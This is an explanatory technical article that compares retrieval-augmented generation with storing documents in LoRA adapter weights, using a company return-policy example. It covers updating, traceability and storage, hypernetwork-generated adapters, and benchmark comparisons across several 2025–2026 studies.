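# Knowledge in model weights or in a searchable corpus: updating it, tracing it and maintaining it

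## What does it mean to put a document in a model's weights or in a searchable corpus?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary) and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that were adjusted during training and stay the same from one question to the next. They also depend on the prompt, which is the text given to the model for a single request. It consists of the user's question and any text the operator has placed around it.

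A model can use a fact in an answer only if the fact is in its weights or its prompt, so an organisation that wants a model to answer from its own documents has two places to put them. It can keep the documents as text in a searchable corpus and copy the relevant passages into the prompt when a question arrives. This is called retrieval grounding or, more commonly, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The organisation can instead train each document into a small set of extra weights, called a document adapter, and let the model answer with no document in the prompt.

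Both designs exist because training ends. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, and *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Su, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes that knowledge as "effectively static" once training is complete. Developers publish a cutoff date for it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation page for a model released in September 2026, gives the knowledge cutoff as June 2026, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says a model may lack accurate information about anything later.

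Text in the prompt can fill such a gap. On his weblog, Willison (2026) quoted a notice from Claude Opus 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic places ahead of a conversation. Anthropic had suspended access to two other models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. Opus 5's training data ended before these events, so the notice describes them and adds that the model has this information "only from this notice".

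A company's whole archive doesn't fit into a prompt, even though the Fable 5.1 prompt holds a million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words. Long prompts also take a lot of memory. For every token, the model's attention layers compute vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use to draw on earlier ones, and the computer must hold these vectors in memory until the answer is done. They take up 84 GB for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a prompt of 128,000 tokens, according to *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025). Retraining the whole model on the archive has drawbacks too. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points to the cost and to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before.

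For example, a company handbook might contain the sentence "Customers may return unused goods within 30 days." Later the company extends the period to 60 days. The handbook was not in the base model's training data, and customers ask about returns every day.

### Keeping the handbook as text

The name and the general form of retrieval-augmented generation come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Earlier systems had already joined a language model to a search component, but only to extract answers word for word from the passages found. Lewis and colleagues attached search to a model that writes free text. Their pipeline, applied to the handbook, runs like this:

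1. Software splits the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut the Wikipedia of December 2018 into chunks of 100 words, which gave 21 million passages. The return rule ends up in one passage together with its neighbouring sentences.
2. An encoder, which is a smaller neural network, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects what the passage is about. An index stores the vectors.
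3. When a customer asks "How long do I have to send back these shoes?", a second encoder turns the question into a vector too. The system scores each passage by the inner product of the two vectors and keeps the k best, with k set to 5 or 10 in the 2020 training runs.
4. The system joins the text of those passages to the question.
5. The model writes its answer from the combined text.

Vectors are useful here because the customer's question shares almost no words with the handbook's sentence. The older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, the 2020 system answered 44.0% correctly with its trained encoders and 31.8% when BM25 replaced them. On a fact-checking task full of proper names, BM25 did slightly better. BM25 is still widely used, and Su and colleagues chose it for their experiments.

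The original system differed from most current ones in how it used the passages. It paired each passage z separately with the question x, computed the probability of an answer y for each pair, and added these up, weighted by the search scores:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Standard practice now is simpler and puts the best passages one after another into a single prompt. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) describes RAG as a family of designs that differ in how they search, combine results, reorder them and use the prompt.

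Lewis and colleagues also made the argument for this design that people still make. Because the store is raw text, it is "human-readable" and "human-writable", so a person can look up what it contains and edit it to change what the system says. They supported the claim about editing with an experiment in which they replaced the whole index with one from another year. The store is readable almost by definition, but whether a person can also see how the model uses it is a separate question, discussed below.

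According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), retrieval is now the default for companies that want answers about their own documents, and errors now typically come from the search instead of the model. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote it accurately. For example, if last year's handbook is still in the index, a customer may get an outdated answer, such as "30 days", supported by a genuine quotation.

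### Turning the handbook into weights

A document adapter usually takes the form of LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to specialise a model. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, and each layer multiplies its input by several of them. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds a correction to it. In the notation of Su and colleagues,

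$$W' = W + AB^{\top}$$

where W has h rows and k columns, A has h rows and r columns, and B has k rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than h or k. (Hu and colleagues write the same correction as BA, with the roles of the letters exchanged.) Training changes A and B only.

Take h = 3, k = 4 and r = 1:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\\0\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad AB^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0&-1\\0&0&0&0\\6&2&0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

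If W has a 5 in its top left corner, W′ has an 8 there. Seven stored numbers produce a correction with twelve entries, but at rank 1 every row of the correction must be a multiple of the same row, here (3, 1, 0, −1). A higher rank loosens that restriction but requires storing more numbers.

The saving is small at this size, but it grows quickly as the matrix gets larger. In Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, h is 4,096 and k is 14,336, so a single matrix W holds about 58.7 million numbers. At rank 2, A and B together hold 2 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 36,864 numbers, about 1,600 times fewer. Su and colleagues count two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, so each document needs about 2.36 million numbers, or 4.72 MB. They use "document" for any chunk of text, even a single passage, so at their settings a handbook of 50 passages would need 50 adapters and about 236 MB.

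Adapters are easy to exchange, because an operator can subtract one from the weights and add another without changing the base model. For GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each specialised version from 350 GB to 35 MB, so that a hundred versions plus the base model fit in 354 GB instead of 35 TB. But they were adapting the model to tasks, such as turning questions into database queries. Back and colleagues observe that an adapter that is good at tasks need not store precise facts reliably. A return period is such a fact, since even a nearly right answer would be wrong.

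Loading an adapter also presupposes knowing which one to load. Su and colleagues call their solution Parametric RAG, and it begins with the same search as ordinary RAG. The system retrieves the best-matching documents, adds their adapters (trained beforehand on rewritten text and on questions with answers) to the weights, and then gives the model the bare question. Tang, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put the contrast into two expressions. With q for the question, c for the retrieved text, θ for the model's weights and Δθ for the sum of the loaded adapters, the model picks the answer y that maximises

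$$P(y \mid c, q;\ \theta) \quad \text{in ordinary RAG}$$
$$P(y \mid q;\ \theta + \Delta\theta) \quad \text{in Parametric RAG}$$

Storing documents in adapters moves them from the model's input to its weights, but the system still has to search for the right adapter. Experiments often obscure this by giving the model the correct one. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) does so, and acknowledges that a working service would need a layer to find or route to adapters, as well as machinery to store and load them. Some researchers do want to remove the search. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) reports about two months of experiments in which one adapter had to answer questions about up to 99 documents with nothing retrieved. The stated goal is tens of thousands of documents.

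Putting a document in a model's weights instead of pasting it into the prompt keeps prompts shorter. Su and colleagues give a deeper reason. They argue that models hold most of their factual knowledge in the weights of their feed-forward layers, and that text in the prompt doesn't change those weights, so a model may never use prompted text as well as it uses what it learned in training. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Text in the prompt does change the inputs to the feed-forward layers, and we can't infer how well a model uses prompted text from where it stores facts, so that has to be measured.

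A cached representation lies between the two designs. Eyuboglu and colleagues freeze the model and train a small set of keys and values for a document, which the model attends to as if the document's text were in the prompt. *Where Should a Document Live* (Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt, cached representations and the weights as separate places to store a document.

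For the passage with the return rule, the designs keep the following:

| Design | Stored in advance | Given to the model with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval grounding | The passage with "within 30 days", and a search entry for it | The text of the passage |
| Parametric RAG | Matrices A and B (2.36 million numbers for Llama-3-8B at rank 2), and a search entry for the passage | A change to the weights, no text |
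| Cached representation | Trained keys and values for the passage | Those keys and values, no text |

### Updating, traceability, storage and inspectability

Four properties determine much of what either design is like to use and maintain. Ease of updating is how little work it takes to make the answers reflect a change in the document. If the return period changes from 30 days to 60, someone can find "30" in the text corpus and replace it, but the adapter has no entry that holds the 30. Storage is the space each document takes up on top of the base model. Traceability is whether someone can get from an answer back to the right version of the document it rests on. Inspectability is whether someone can find out what the stored material contains and what the model relied on when it answered.

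Tang and colleagues rate the designs on several of these points. They call ordinary RAG easy to update and highly interpretable, and Parametric RAG hard to update and low in interpretability. They rate storage as "high" for ordinary RAG and "very high" for Parametric RAG, which understates the difference, because a hundred words of plain text take less than a kilobyte and the adapter takes 4.72 MB. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they give no measurements to support them. The researchers do not rate traceability.

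Traceability and inspectability are different, though a cited passage seems to provide both. A system can log which passages the search returned or which adapters it loaded, and someone can use the log to trace an answer back to the handbook. But the log cannot show that the model used what it received. In 2020, Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions. When no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, it still got 11.8% of the questions right, whether from its weights or from indirect clues in the passages. When it wrote about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on a particular passage for the start of a book title, then finished the title without depending on any one passage. The same model could also complete the title without retrieval.

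One way to test whether a model's answer came from its weights or from supplied text is to put a false answer in the text. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) does this with ATLAS, a model built to work with retrieved text. If the false answer is "Milan" and the model answers "Milan", the answer came from the text. ATLAS gave the false answer in some cases and the one stored in its weights in others.

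The handbook has the same problem. Thirty days is a common return period, so a base model may well produce it without any handbook. An answer of "30 days" that cites the right passage would then be correct and traceable, but it would not show whether the passage affected the answer. Once the handbook changes to 60 days, it disagrees with the model's original weights, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. An answer of "60 days" then suggests that the answer came from the handbook, while "30 days" could come from the original weights or from an old passage or adapter that nobody removed.

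## How is a document turned into an adapter?

An operator can make an adapter by training it on the document, which takes seconds or minutes, or by passing the document through a second network that outputs the adapter's matrices in less than a second. *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, divides the methods this way. Some newer designs no longer keep a separate adapter for each document.

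### Training an adapter on one document

In Parametric RAG, Su and colleagues train all the adapters before anyone asks a question. Suppose the handbook now contains the sentence "Customers may return unused goods within 60 days." The procedure for that passage is as follows:

1. The language model rewrites the passage in other words, for example "Unused items can go back to the shop for up to 60 days." Su and colleagues use one rewrite per passage.
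2. The model writes three questions about the passage, with answers. One might be "How long do customers have to return unused goods?", with the answer "60 days".
3. Software joins the rewrite, one question and its answer into a single sequence of tokens. Three questions give three sequences.
4. Training adjusts the matrices A and B so that the model predicts these sequences better.
5. The operator stores A and B and records which passage they belong to.

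Step 4 minimises this loss:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t};\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here x runs over the three sequences, T is the length of a sequence, and $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before token t. Each token adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives "60" a probability of 0.5, the token adds 0.69, and at 0.99 it adds only 0.01. The sum includes the tokens of the rewrite, the question and the answer, because three questions rarely cover everything in a passage. Su and colleagues go through the sequences once and adapt only the feed-forward layers.

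The first two steps help because a model can learn to recite a text and still fail to answer questions about it. Su and colleagues take this finding from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models repeatedly on the same documents. A model that has only seen the handbook's sentence learns to continue "Customers may return unused goods within" with "60", but a customer may ask about sending back shoes in quite different words. The rewrite and the questions give the model more wordings that lead to the same fact.

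Su and colleagues tested this by leaving out the rewrite, the questions or both. Scores fell consistently when they trained on the raw passage alone, and dropping the questions lowered them more than dropping the rewrite. A model with 1 billion parameters scored about the same whether it had written its own training material or an 8-billion-parameter model had written it.

Su and colleagues also pasted the rewrites and questions into the prompt of an ordinary RAG system, to test whether the extra text alone could explain the adapters' benefit. Llama-3-8B did worse with that prompt than with adapters on all four sets of test questions. They describe the adapters' advantage as consistent, but in their own results the 1-billion-parameter Llama did better with the pasted text on two of the four sets.

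An adapter can also pick up things other than facts. In one experiment, each adapter started from weights already trained on 600 sample questions instead of from random numbers. The samples came from the same benchmarks but included no test questions. Scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, Llama-3-8B's F1 score rose from 0.356 to 0.450. F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, so a model scores higher when it answers in the expected form. Su and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to this.

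### Finding the adapters and adding them together

Nobody can search the matrices A and B for the words in a question, so Parametric RAG still needs the search index over the text. BM25 picks three passages, and the system adds up their adapters. With n adapters and a fixed scaling factor α, the change to a weight matrix is

$$\Delta W = \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j B_j^{\top}$$

Each question gets its own sum. If the search picks the wrong passages, the model gets the wrong adapters.

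The formula also shows a weakness. When a vector v enters the layer, the output is

$$W'v = Wv + \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j\,(B_j^{\top} v)$$

so every loaded adapter contributes to every token. Ideally, $B_j^{\top}v$ would be close to zero whenever the token has nothing to do with document j. Nothing in the training encourages this, because each adapter trains alone and only on questions about its own document.

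*Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that summing separately trained adapters loses the connections between documents. Suppose one handbook passage grants members 60 days and another explains who counts as a member. The model can relate the passages when both are in the prompt, but when each is in its own adapter, it has to combine facts that never appeared together in a training sequence.

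### Training the adapter to imitate a model that has the text

The training sequences also differ from the model's input in use. In training, the answer "60 days" comes after a rewritten passage that contains it, so the model can lower its loss by copying from a few lines earlier. A customer's question comes without that passage.

Context distillation avoids this problem by running the same model in two roles. The teacher has the document c in its prompt, and the student has only the question q and the adapter. Training changes the adapter until the student's probabilities for an answer y come close to the teacher's:

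$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y\mid c,q;\theta)\ \big\|\ P(y\mid q;\theta+\Delta\theta)\big)\Big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the distributions that define ordinary RAG and Parametric RAG, so minimizing it trains the adapter to substitute for the text. If the teacher model misreads the passage in its prompt, the adapter learns the same misreading.

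The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a single correct answer. The teacher might give "60" a probability of 0.9 and "sixty" most of the rest. Distillation trains on these probabilities, whereas ordinary next-token training treats "60" as the only right continuation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two objectives halfway through training a network that generates adapters. On SQuAD, a reading test with short Wikipedia passages, distillation reached 81.9% of the score that the model gets with the passage in its prompt, and next-token training reached 76.3%.

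Distilling documents one at a time is slow, because each adapter needs many practice questions. On 100 SQuAD passages, distilling with 20 generated questions per passage took 129 seconds and reached 50.6% of the score the model gets when it has the text. With 100 questions per passage, it took more than ten minutes and reached 65.0%. But when Charakorn and colleagues distilled on the actual test question, they reached 98.8% in under nine seconds. A rank-8 adapter evidently has room for the answer to one question, but it is hard to prepare one for questions that aren't known in advance.

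### Generating the adapter with a hypernetwork

Developers train a hypernetwork once on many documents. It can then turn a new document into an adapter in a single pass, without further training. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes this approach.

*Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a network for Parametric RAG. Doc-to-LoRA (Charakorn and colleagues) and the method in *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) followed in February 2026. All three methods run the document through a language model and take as input its internal states, which are the vectors that the layers compute for each token.

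| | Dynamic Parametric RAG | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the hypernetwork | One vector, the final state of the document's last token | The states of all tokens, at every layer | The states of 148 extra "memory" tokens, at every layer |
| Weights changed | Three feed-forward matrices in each layer | One feed-forward matrix in each layer (the down-projection) | All the linear matrices in each layer, including those for attention |
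| Training target | Adapters made by Parametric RAG | The same model with the text in its prompt | The text itself, then answers to questions |
| Time to generate | About 0.2 s for three passages | 0.2 to 0.6 s for a long document | 0.3 s for a text of up to 1,150 tokens |

The times come from different models and hardware, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters*, Su, Mo and colleagues (2025) measured a training time of 15 seconds per passage for an adapter trained the original way, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, a handbook of 50 passages takes about 13 minutes.

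In **Dynamic Parametric RAG**, Tan and colleagues first make a set of adapters by the slow method and then train the hypernetwork, which they call a translator, to reproduce them. The training loss combines the next-token loss from Parametric RAG, the squared difference between the generated and trained adapter weights, and a KL term that compares the model's predictions under the two adapters. The operator can then delete the trained adapters. When a question arrives, the system searches as before, generates an adapter for each retrieved passage and merges the adapters.

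The translator is very small. For each matrix in the adapter, it reduces the document's vector to a few numbers, then expands these into the matrix. Tan and colleagues calculate the translator's storage using a version that reduces the vector to two numbers. For every document, each matrix is then a weighted mix of the same two fixed matrices. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, with six matrices to generate in each, so 336 numbers determine all 3.53 million in the adapter. These seem too few to carry many exact facts. Su, Mo and colleagues also suspect that a single vector is too little to start from.

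Merging adds another difficulty. According to Chen and colleagues, Dynamic Parametric RAG averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately and then multiplies the averages, which differs from adding the products. Suppose one document has $A_1=B_1=(1,0)^{\top}$ and another has $A_2=B_2=(0,1)^{\top}$. Then

$$A_1B_1^{\top}+A_2B_2^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tfrac{A_1+A_2}{2}\Big(\tfrac{B_1+B_2}{2}\Big)^{\!\top}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\[2pt]\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$$

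The top right and bottom left entries of the second matrix come from neither document.

Tan and colleagues report that their method beats ordinary RAG across model sizes and matches or exceeds Parametric RAG in various settings. Chen and colleagues point out that the translator's training questions came from the same question sets as the test questions. Other groups have rerun the method with mixed results.

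Chen and colleagues avoid merging adapters by joining the retrieved documents into one text and generating a single adapter from it. They use a hypernetwork trained by distillation, partly on questions that span two documents. The prompt keeps a row of placeholder tokens where the text would have been. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, their method's average F1 was 36.1, against 33.8 for ordinary RAG and 29.6 for Dynamic Parametric RAG. Each adapter is specific to the combination of documents retrieved for one question, so individual documents don't have their own adapters.

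**Doc-to-LoRA**, by Charakorn and colleagues, gives its hypernetwork much more information about the document. For each layer, eight learned query vectors attend to the states of all the document's tokens. Each of the eight results supplies one row of one LoRA matrix and one column of the other, so the adapter has rank 8. The system cuts a long document into chunks and places the chunks' matrices side by side, which is equivalent to summing their adapters, as Parametric RAG does. But Doc-to-LoRA's training includes documents split into up to eight chunks, so the hypernetwork learns to produce adapters that work when summed.

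The hypernetwork was trained on about 3.2 million texts. A larger model wrote ten questions for each web text. The base model, Gemma-2-2B, answered them with the text in its prompt, and its probabilities served as the training target. Training took about five days on eight H200 GPUs. Each new base model needs its own hypernetwork.

The first test by Charakorn and colleagues hides a sentence with a four-digit number in a long filler text and asks for the number. Gemma-2-2B can take in 8,000 tokens and fails beyond that. With a generated adapter and no text in the prompt, it gave the number with almost perfect accuracy for texts of up to 40,000 tokens. For a text of 128,000 tokens, answering with the adapter required less than 50 MB of extra memory, compared with more than 12 GB when the text was in the prompt. The test is narrow. They trained a special version of the hypernetwork for it, using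 the same question as in the test, so the hypernetwork only had to learn to pass on one number.

The question-answering tests are closer to the handbook case. In each of them the hypernetwork received the right document.

| Test | F1 with the text in the prompt | Share of that score from the adapter alone |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short passages) | 0.87 | 82.5% |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 0.45 | 65.5% |
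| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 0.75 | 90.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (long documents) | 0.34 | 85.7% |
| MultiFieldQA (long documents) | 0.39 | 48.1% |
| QASPER (research papers) | 0.38 | 53.4% |

The hypernetwork had trained on other examples from the first three tests, but leaving these out of training made little difference on SQuAD and ROPES and lowered the result on DROP. Doubling the rank to 16 raised the SQuAD result to 89.6%. The documents in the last three tests have up to 32,000 tokens, although no training text had more than 2,344. The high share on 2WikiMultihopQA should be read with some caution, because models can answer many of its questions without any document. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 27.8 on it without the text in the prompt and 48.7 with it.

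Charakorn and colleagues also report two failures. When they used Mistral-7B as the base model, adapters for long documents gave no improvement over having no document, and the researchers don't explain why. In the second case, they generated an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked the model unrelated questions from SQuAD. It scored 0.096 with the adapter and 0.201 without it. All the practice questions in training had been about the document, and the researchers suspect that the hypernetwork learned to assume questions always would be. If they are right, loading an adapter for the wrong passage can suppress things the model already knew.

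Liu and colleagues designed SHINE to avoid the bottleneck that limits Dynamic Parametric RAG. They append 148 memory tokens to the text and collect the states of these tokens at every layer. They use 148 so that the states contain at least as many numbers as the adapter. A small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, then passes information between the memory tokens and between the layers, and SHINE reshapes the output directly into LoRA matrices of rank 8.

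Training starts with 6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The hypernetwork turns a text into an adapter, and the base model has to reproduce the text from the adapter alone. In half the cases, the hypernetwork doesn't receive the last 10% to 30% of the text, and the model also has to generate the missing part. Training then continues on questions and answers, because reproducing a text is not enough to answer questions about it.

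On texts with 15 questions each, Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 55.6 with a generated adapter, compared with 23.2 with no document and 69.4 with the text in its prompt. Fine-tuning an adapter of the same rank for each text took 29 seconds and reached 33.0. On SQuAD, the model scored 63.6 with the generated adapter and 86.8 with the text in its prompt. When Liu and colleagues added distracting passages until the input averaged 2,000 tokens, the score fell to 37.5 with the adapter and to 84.9 with the text in the prompt.

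SHINE scored higher than a model with the text in its prompt on some tests, for example 40.7 against 34.2 on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. But the hypernetwork had trained on MS MARCO and the other model had not, so part of the gap may come from learning the expected style of answer. Charakorn and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they tested an earlier hypernetwork, Generative Adapter, on SQuAD with Mistral-7B. It got an F1 of 0.632, against 0.519 for the model with the text, but its answers were much shorter and contained only 64% of the reference words, against 92%.

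Neither SHINE nor Doc-to-LoRA includes a search component, so an operator would have to add one. If the system generates adapters on demand, as Dynamic Parametric RAG does, it also has to keep the documents as text. It can then regenerate an adapter from the current text at any time, which preserves the link between document and adapter. The adapter also depends on the hypernetwork, so a new version of it can change the model's answers even if the document stays the same.

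### Sharing weights between documents

Su, Mo and colleagues question whether each document needs its own adapter, given how much vocabulary and subject matter documents have in common. Their method, Poly-PRAG, stores 20 adapters for a whole collection. Each document has a row of 20 routing weights in every layer, and these determine how the system mixes the shared matrices:

$$A=\sum_{i=1}^{20}\alpha_i A^{(i)},\qquad B=\sum_{i=1}^{20}\alpha_i B^{(i)}$$

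Training adjusts the adapters and the routing weights together, on rewrites and questions from all the documents. Mixing the A and B matrices separately should do less harm here than in Dynamic Parametric RAG, because the adapters are trained with their matrices mixed this way. BM25 still has to find the passages for each question, and the routing weights of those passages then determine how the adapters are mixed.

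With Llama-3-8B, Poly-PRAG had an average F1 of 42.7, slightly higher than the 41.6 for separate adapters. The difference was larger with the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 32.7 against 27.0. When the researchers gave every adapter the same weight for every document, the F1 for Llama-3-8B fell to 35.5, so the routing matters. Encoding took 4.8 seconds per document instead of 15. Each test collection had only 300 documents, and Su, Mo and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may require more adapters.

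Only the routing weights are specific to one document. The facts have to be in the shared adapters, so training on one document can also change the answers about another. It is less clear what the adapters have learned. Su, Mo and colleagues grouped the routing weights on HotpotQA and found that questions about an occupation two people share fell into the same group, even though the people differed. This suggests that the adapters specialise partly in types of question.

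An operator can add a document to Poly-PRAG by training only a new row of routing weights. In a test with 3% of the documents held back, this gave an F1 of 41.4, compared with 42.5 when the adapters were trained on all the documents. The same model scored 39.5 on these questions with no documents, so the documents account for only a small part of either score. If none of the 20 adapters encodes a fact in the new document, such as a 60-day return period, a new mix of them is unlikely to produce it.

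*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a hypernetwork that outputs one fixed adapter, but for an entire corpus containing a large collection of facts. The researchers trained and tested it with tens of millions of questions across 39 subject areas, and found that performance improves predictably as the hypernetwork grows.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, also put the whole corpus into one set of weights, and they remove the search engine. RING adds a copy of the feed-forward block to every layer of the model. The original block keeps the general knowledge, the copy (the "knowledge expert") takes in the corpus, and a router sends each token to one or the other. Training has three stages:

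1. The knowledge expert trains on the corpus, which Xu and colleagues cut into fragments of three sentences, each with the title of its document. This stage changes two of the expert's three matrices.
2. The model learns from examples to write out a relevant fragment first and then the answer. Only the router and the third matrix change, so that the training does not overwrite the stored text.
3. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, favours correct answers in the right format and fragments whose wording matches the original document.

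"Search" in RING means that the model writes a fragment from memory. The third stage raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.1%.

Xu and colleagues tested RING on about 170,000 news articles from June and July 2025, too recent to be in the base model's training data. On English questions, Qwen3-8B answered 6.8% correctly by itself and 35.1% with RING. Ordinary RAG got 33.8% with one passage in the prompt, and 39.5% with reranking, in which a second model re-sorted the ten best passages and kept three. With the larger Qwen3-14B, RING got 41.2% in English, compared with 38.3% for RAG with reranking. In Chinese, RAG with reranking scored higher than RING with both models.

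With the 8-billion-parameter model, RING produced its first token after 0.40 seconds, while the stronger RAG version took 4.05 seconds. But RING first generates the recalled fragment, which is about 200 tokens long, so its answer starts after the 0.40-second mark.

No part of RING's weights corresponds to a particular article, because all 170,000 went into the same matrices. The only link to an article is the title and fragment that the model writes before its answer. Xu and colleagues warn that the model may compress, paraphrase or sometimes distort this text. An operator also can't replace one article by swapping an adapter, since any change to the corpus requires further training.

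## How accurately does a model answer from an adapter?

In the experiments that introduced Parametric RAG, models usually answered better from adapters than from retrieved text. Su and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA require facts from several passages, PopQA asks for facts about named entities, and ComplexWebQuestions has multi-step questions. For each question, the model received the three Wikipedia passages that BM25 ranked highest, either as text or as summed adapters. The table gives F1 scores for the first 300 questions of each set.

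| Model | Passages given as | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | PopQA | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Text | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.184 | 0.373 |
| | Adapters | 0.276 | 0.200 | 0.221 | 0.348 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Text | 0.243 | 0.207 | 0.100 | 0.282 |
| | Adapters | 0.303 | 0.217 | 0.189 | 0.328 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Text | 0.337 | 0.228 | 0.161 | 0.355 |
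| | Adapters | 0.393 | 0.356 | 0.241 | 0.454 |

Adapters scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons and lower only on two sets, both with the smallest model. Su and colleagues concluded that larger models make better use of adapters. Other researchers have since objected that F1 favors short answers and that the models had probably seen the Wikipedia articles in training.

### Short answers and the F1 score

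F1 combines two quantities. Precision P is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and recall R is the share of the reference words that occur in the model's answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A long answer has low precision even if it is correct. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a news story about an accident involving the singer Tamar Braxton. The question was "What did Tamar Braxton fracture in the accident?", and the reference answer was "her nose".

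| Model has | Answer | P | R | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | "Tamar Braxton fractured her ankle in an accident." | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.22 | No |
| The text | "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth." | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 | Yes |
| The adapter | "her nose." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |

The answer from the text has ten words, two of which match the reference. Its F1 score is therefore much closer to the wrong answer's than to the adapter's, although it contains everything the question asked for. Adapters tend to produce short answers because their training includes questions with short answers.

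Tang and colleagues replaced F1 with answer-presence accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or an equivalent. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on 96.7% of a sample of 300. They also removed the sample questions that the original experiments had used on some of the sets, because these show the model being tested what an answer should look like.

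They then repeated the comparison on the same four question sets. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy averaged 22.0% without documents, 25.6% with adapters and 28.0% with text. The order was the same for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. But with Qwen2.5-7B, adapters still scored higher than text, at 33.3% against 31.3%, so the choice of metric doesn't fully explain the original result.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, adapters' lead over retrieved text comes from question sets on which the text lowered accuracy. On ComplexWebQuestions, the model answered 33.7% of the questions correctly with no document, 26.0% with text and 44.7% with adapters. The effect on 2WikiMultihopQA was similar but smaller. On HotpotQA and PopQA, where text raised accuracy, text also beat adapters, by 34.7% to 26.7% and by 36.7% to 31.3%.

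### Giving the model the right passage

BM25 often picks passages that don't contain the answer, and a comparison based on its choices tests the search as much as the adapters. Tang and colleagues therefore ran HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA again with the correct passages. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| Question set | No document | Adapters, BM25 passages | Adapters, correct passages | Text, BM25 passages | Text, correct passages |
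|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.0 | 28.7 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 57.0 |
| HotpotQA | 20.3 | 26.7 | 32.3 | 34.7 | 67.3 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, switching to the correct passages raised the score by 34 points when the model could read them and by 2 points when it had their adapters. If the adapters held the contents of their passages, the second gain should have been far larger.

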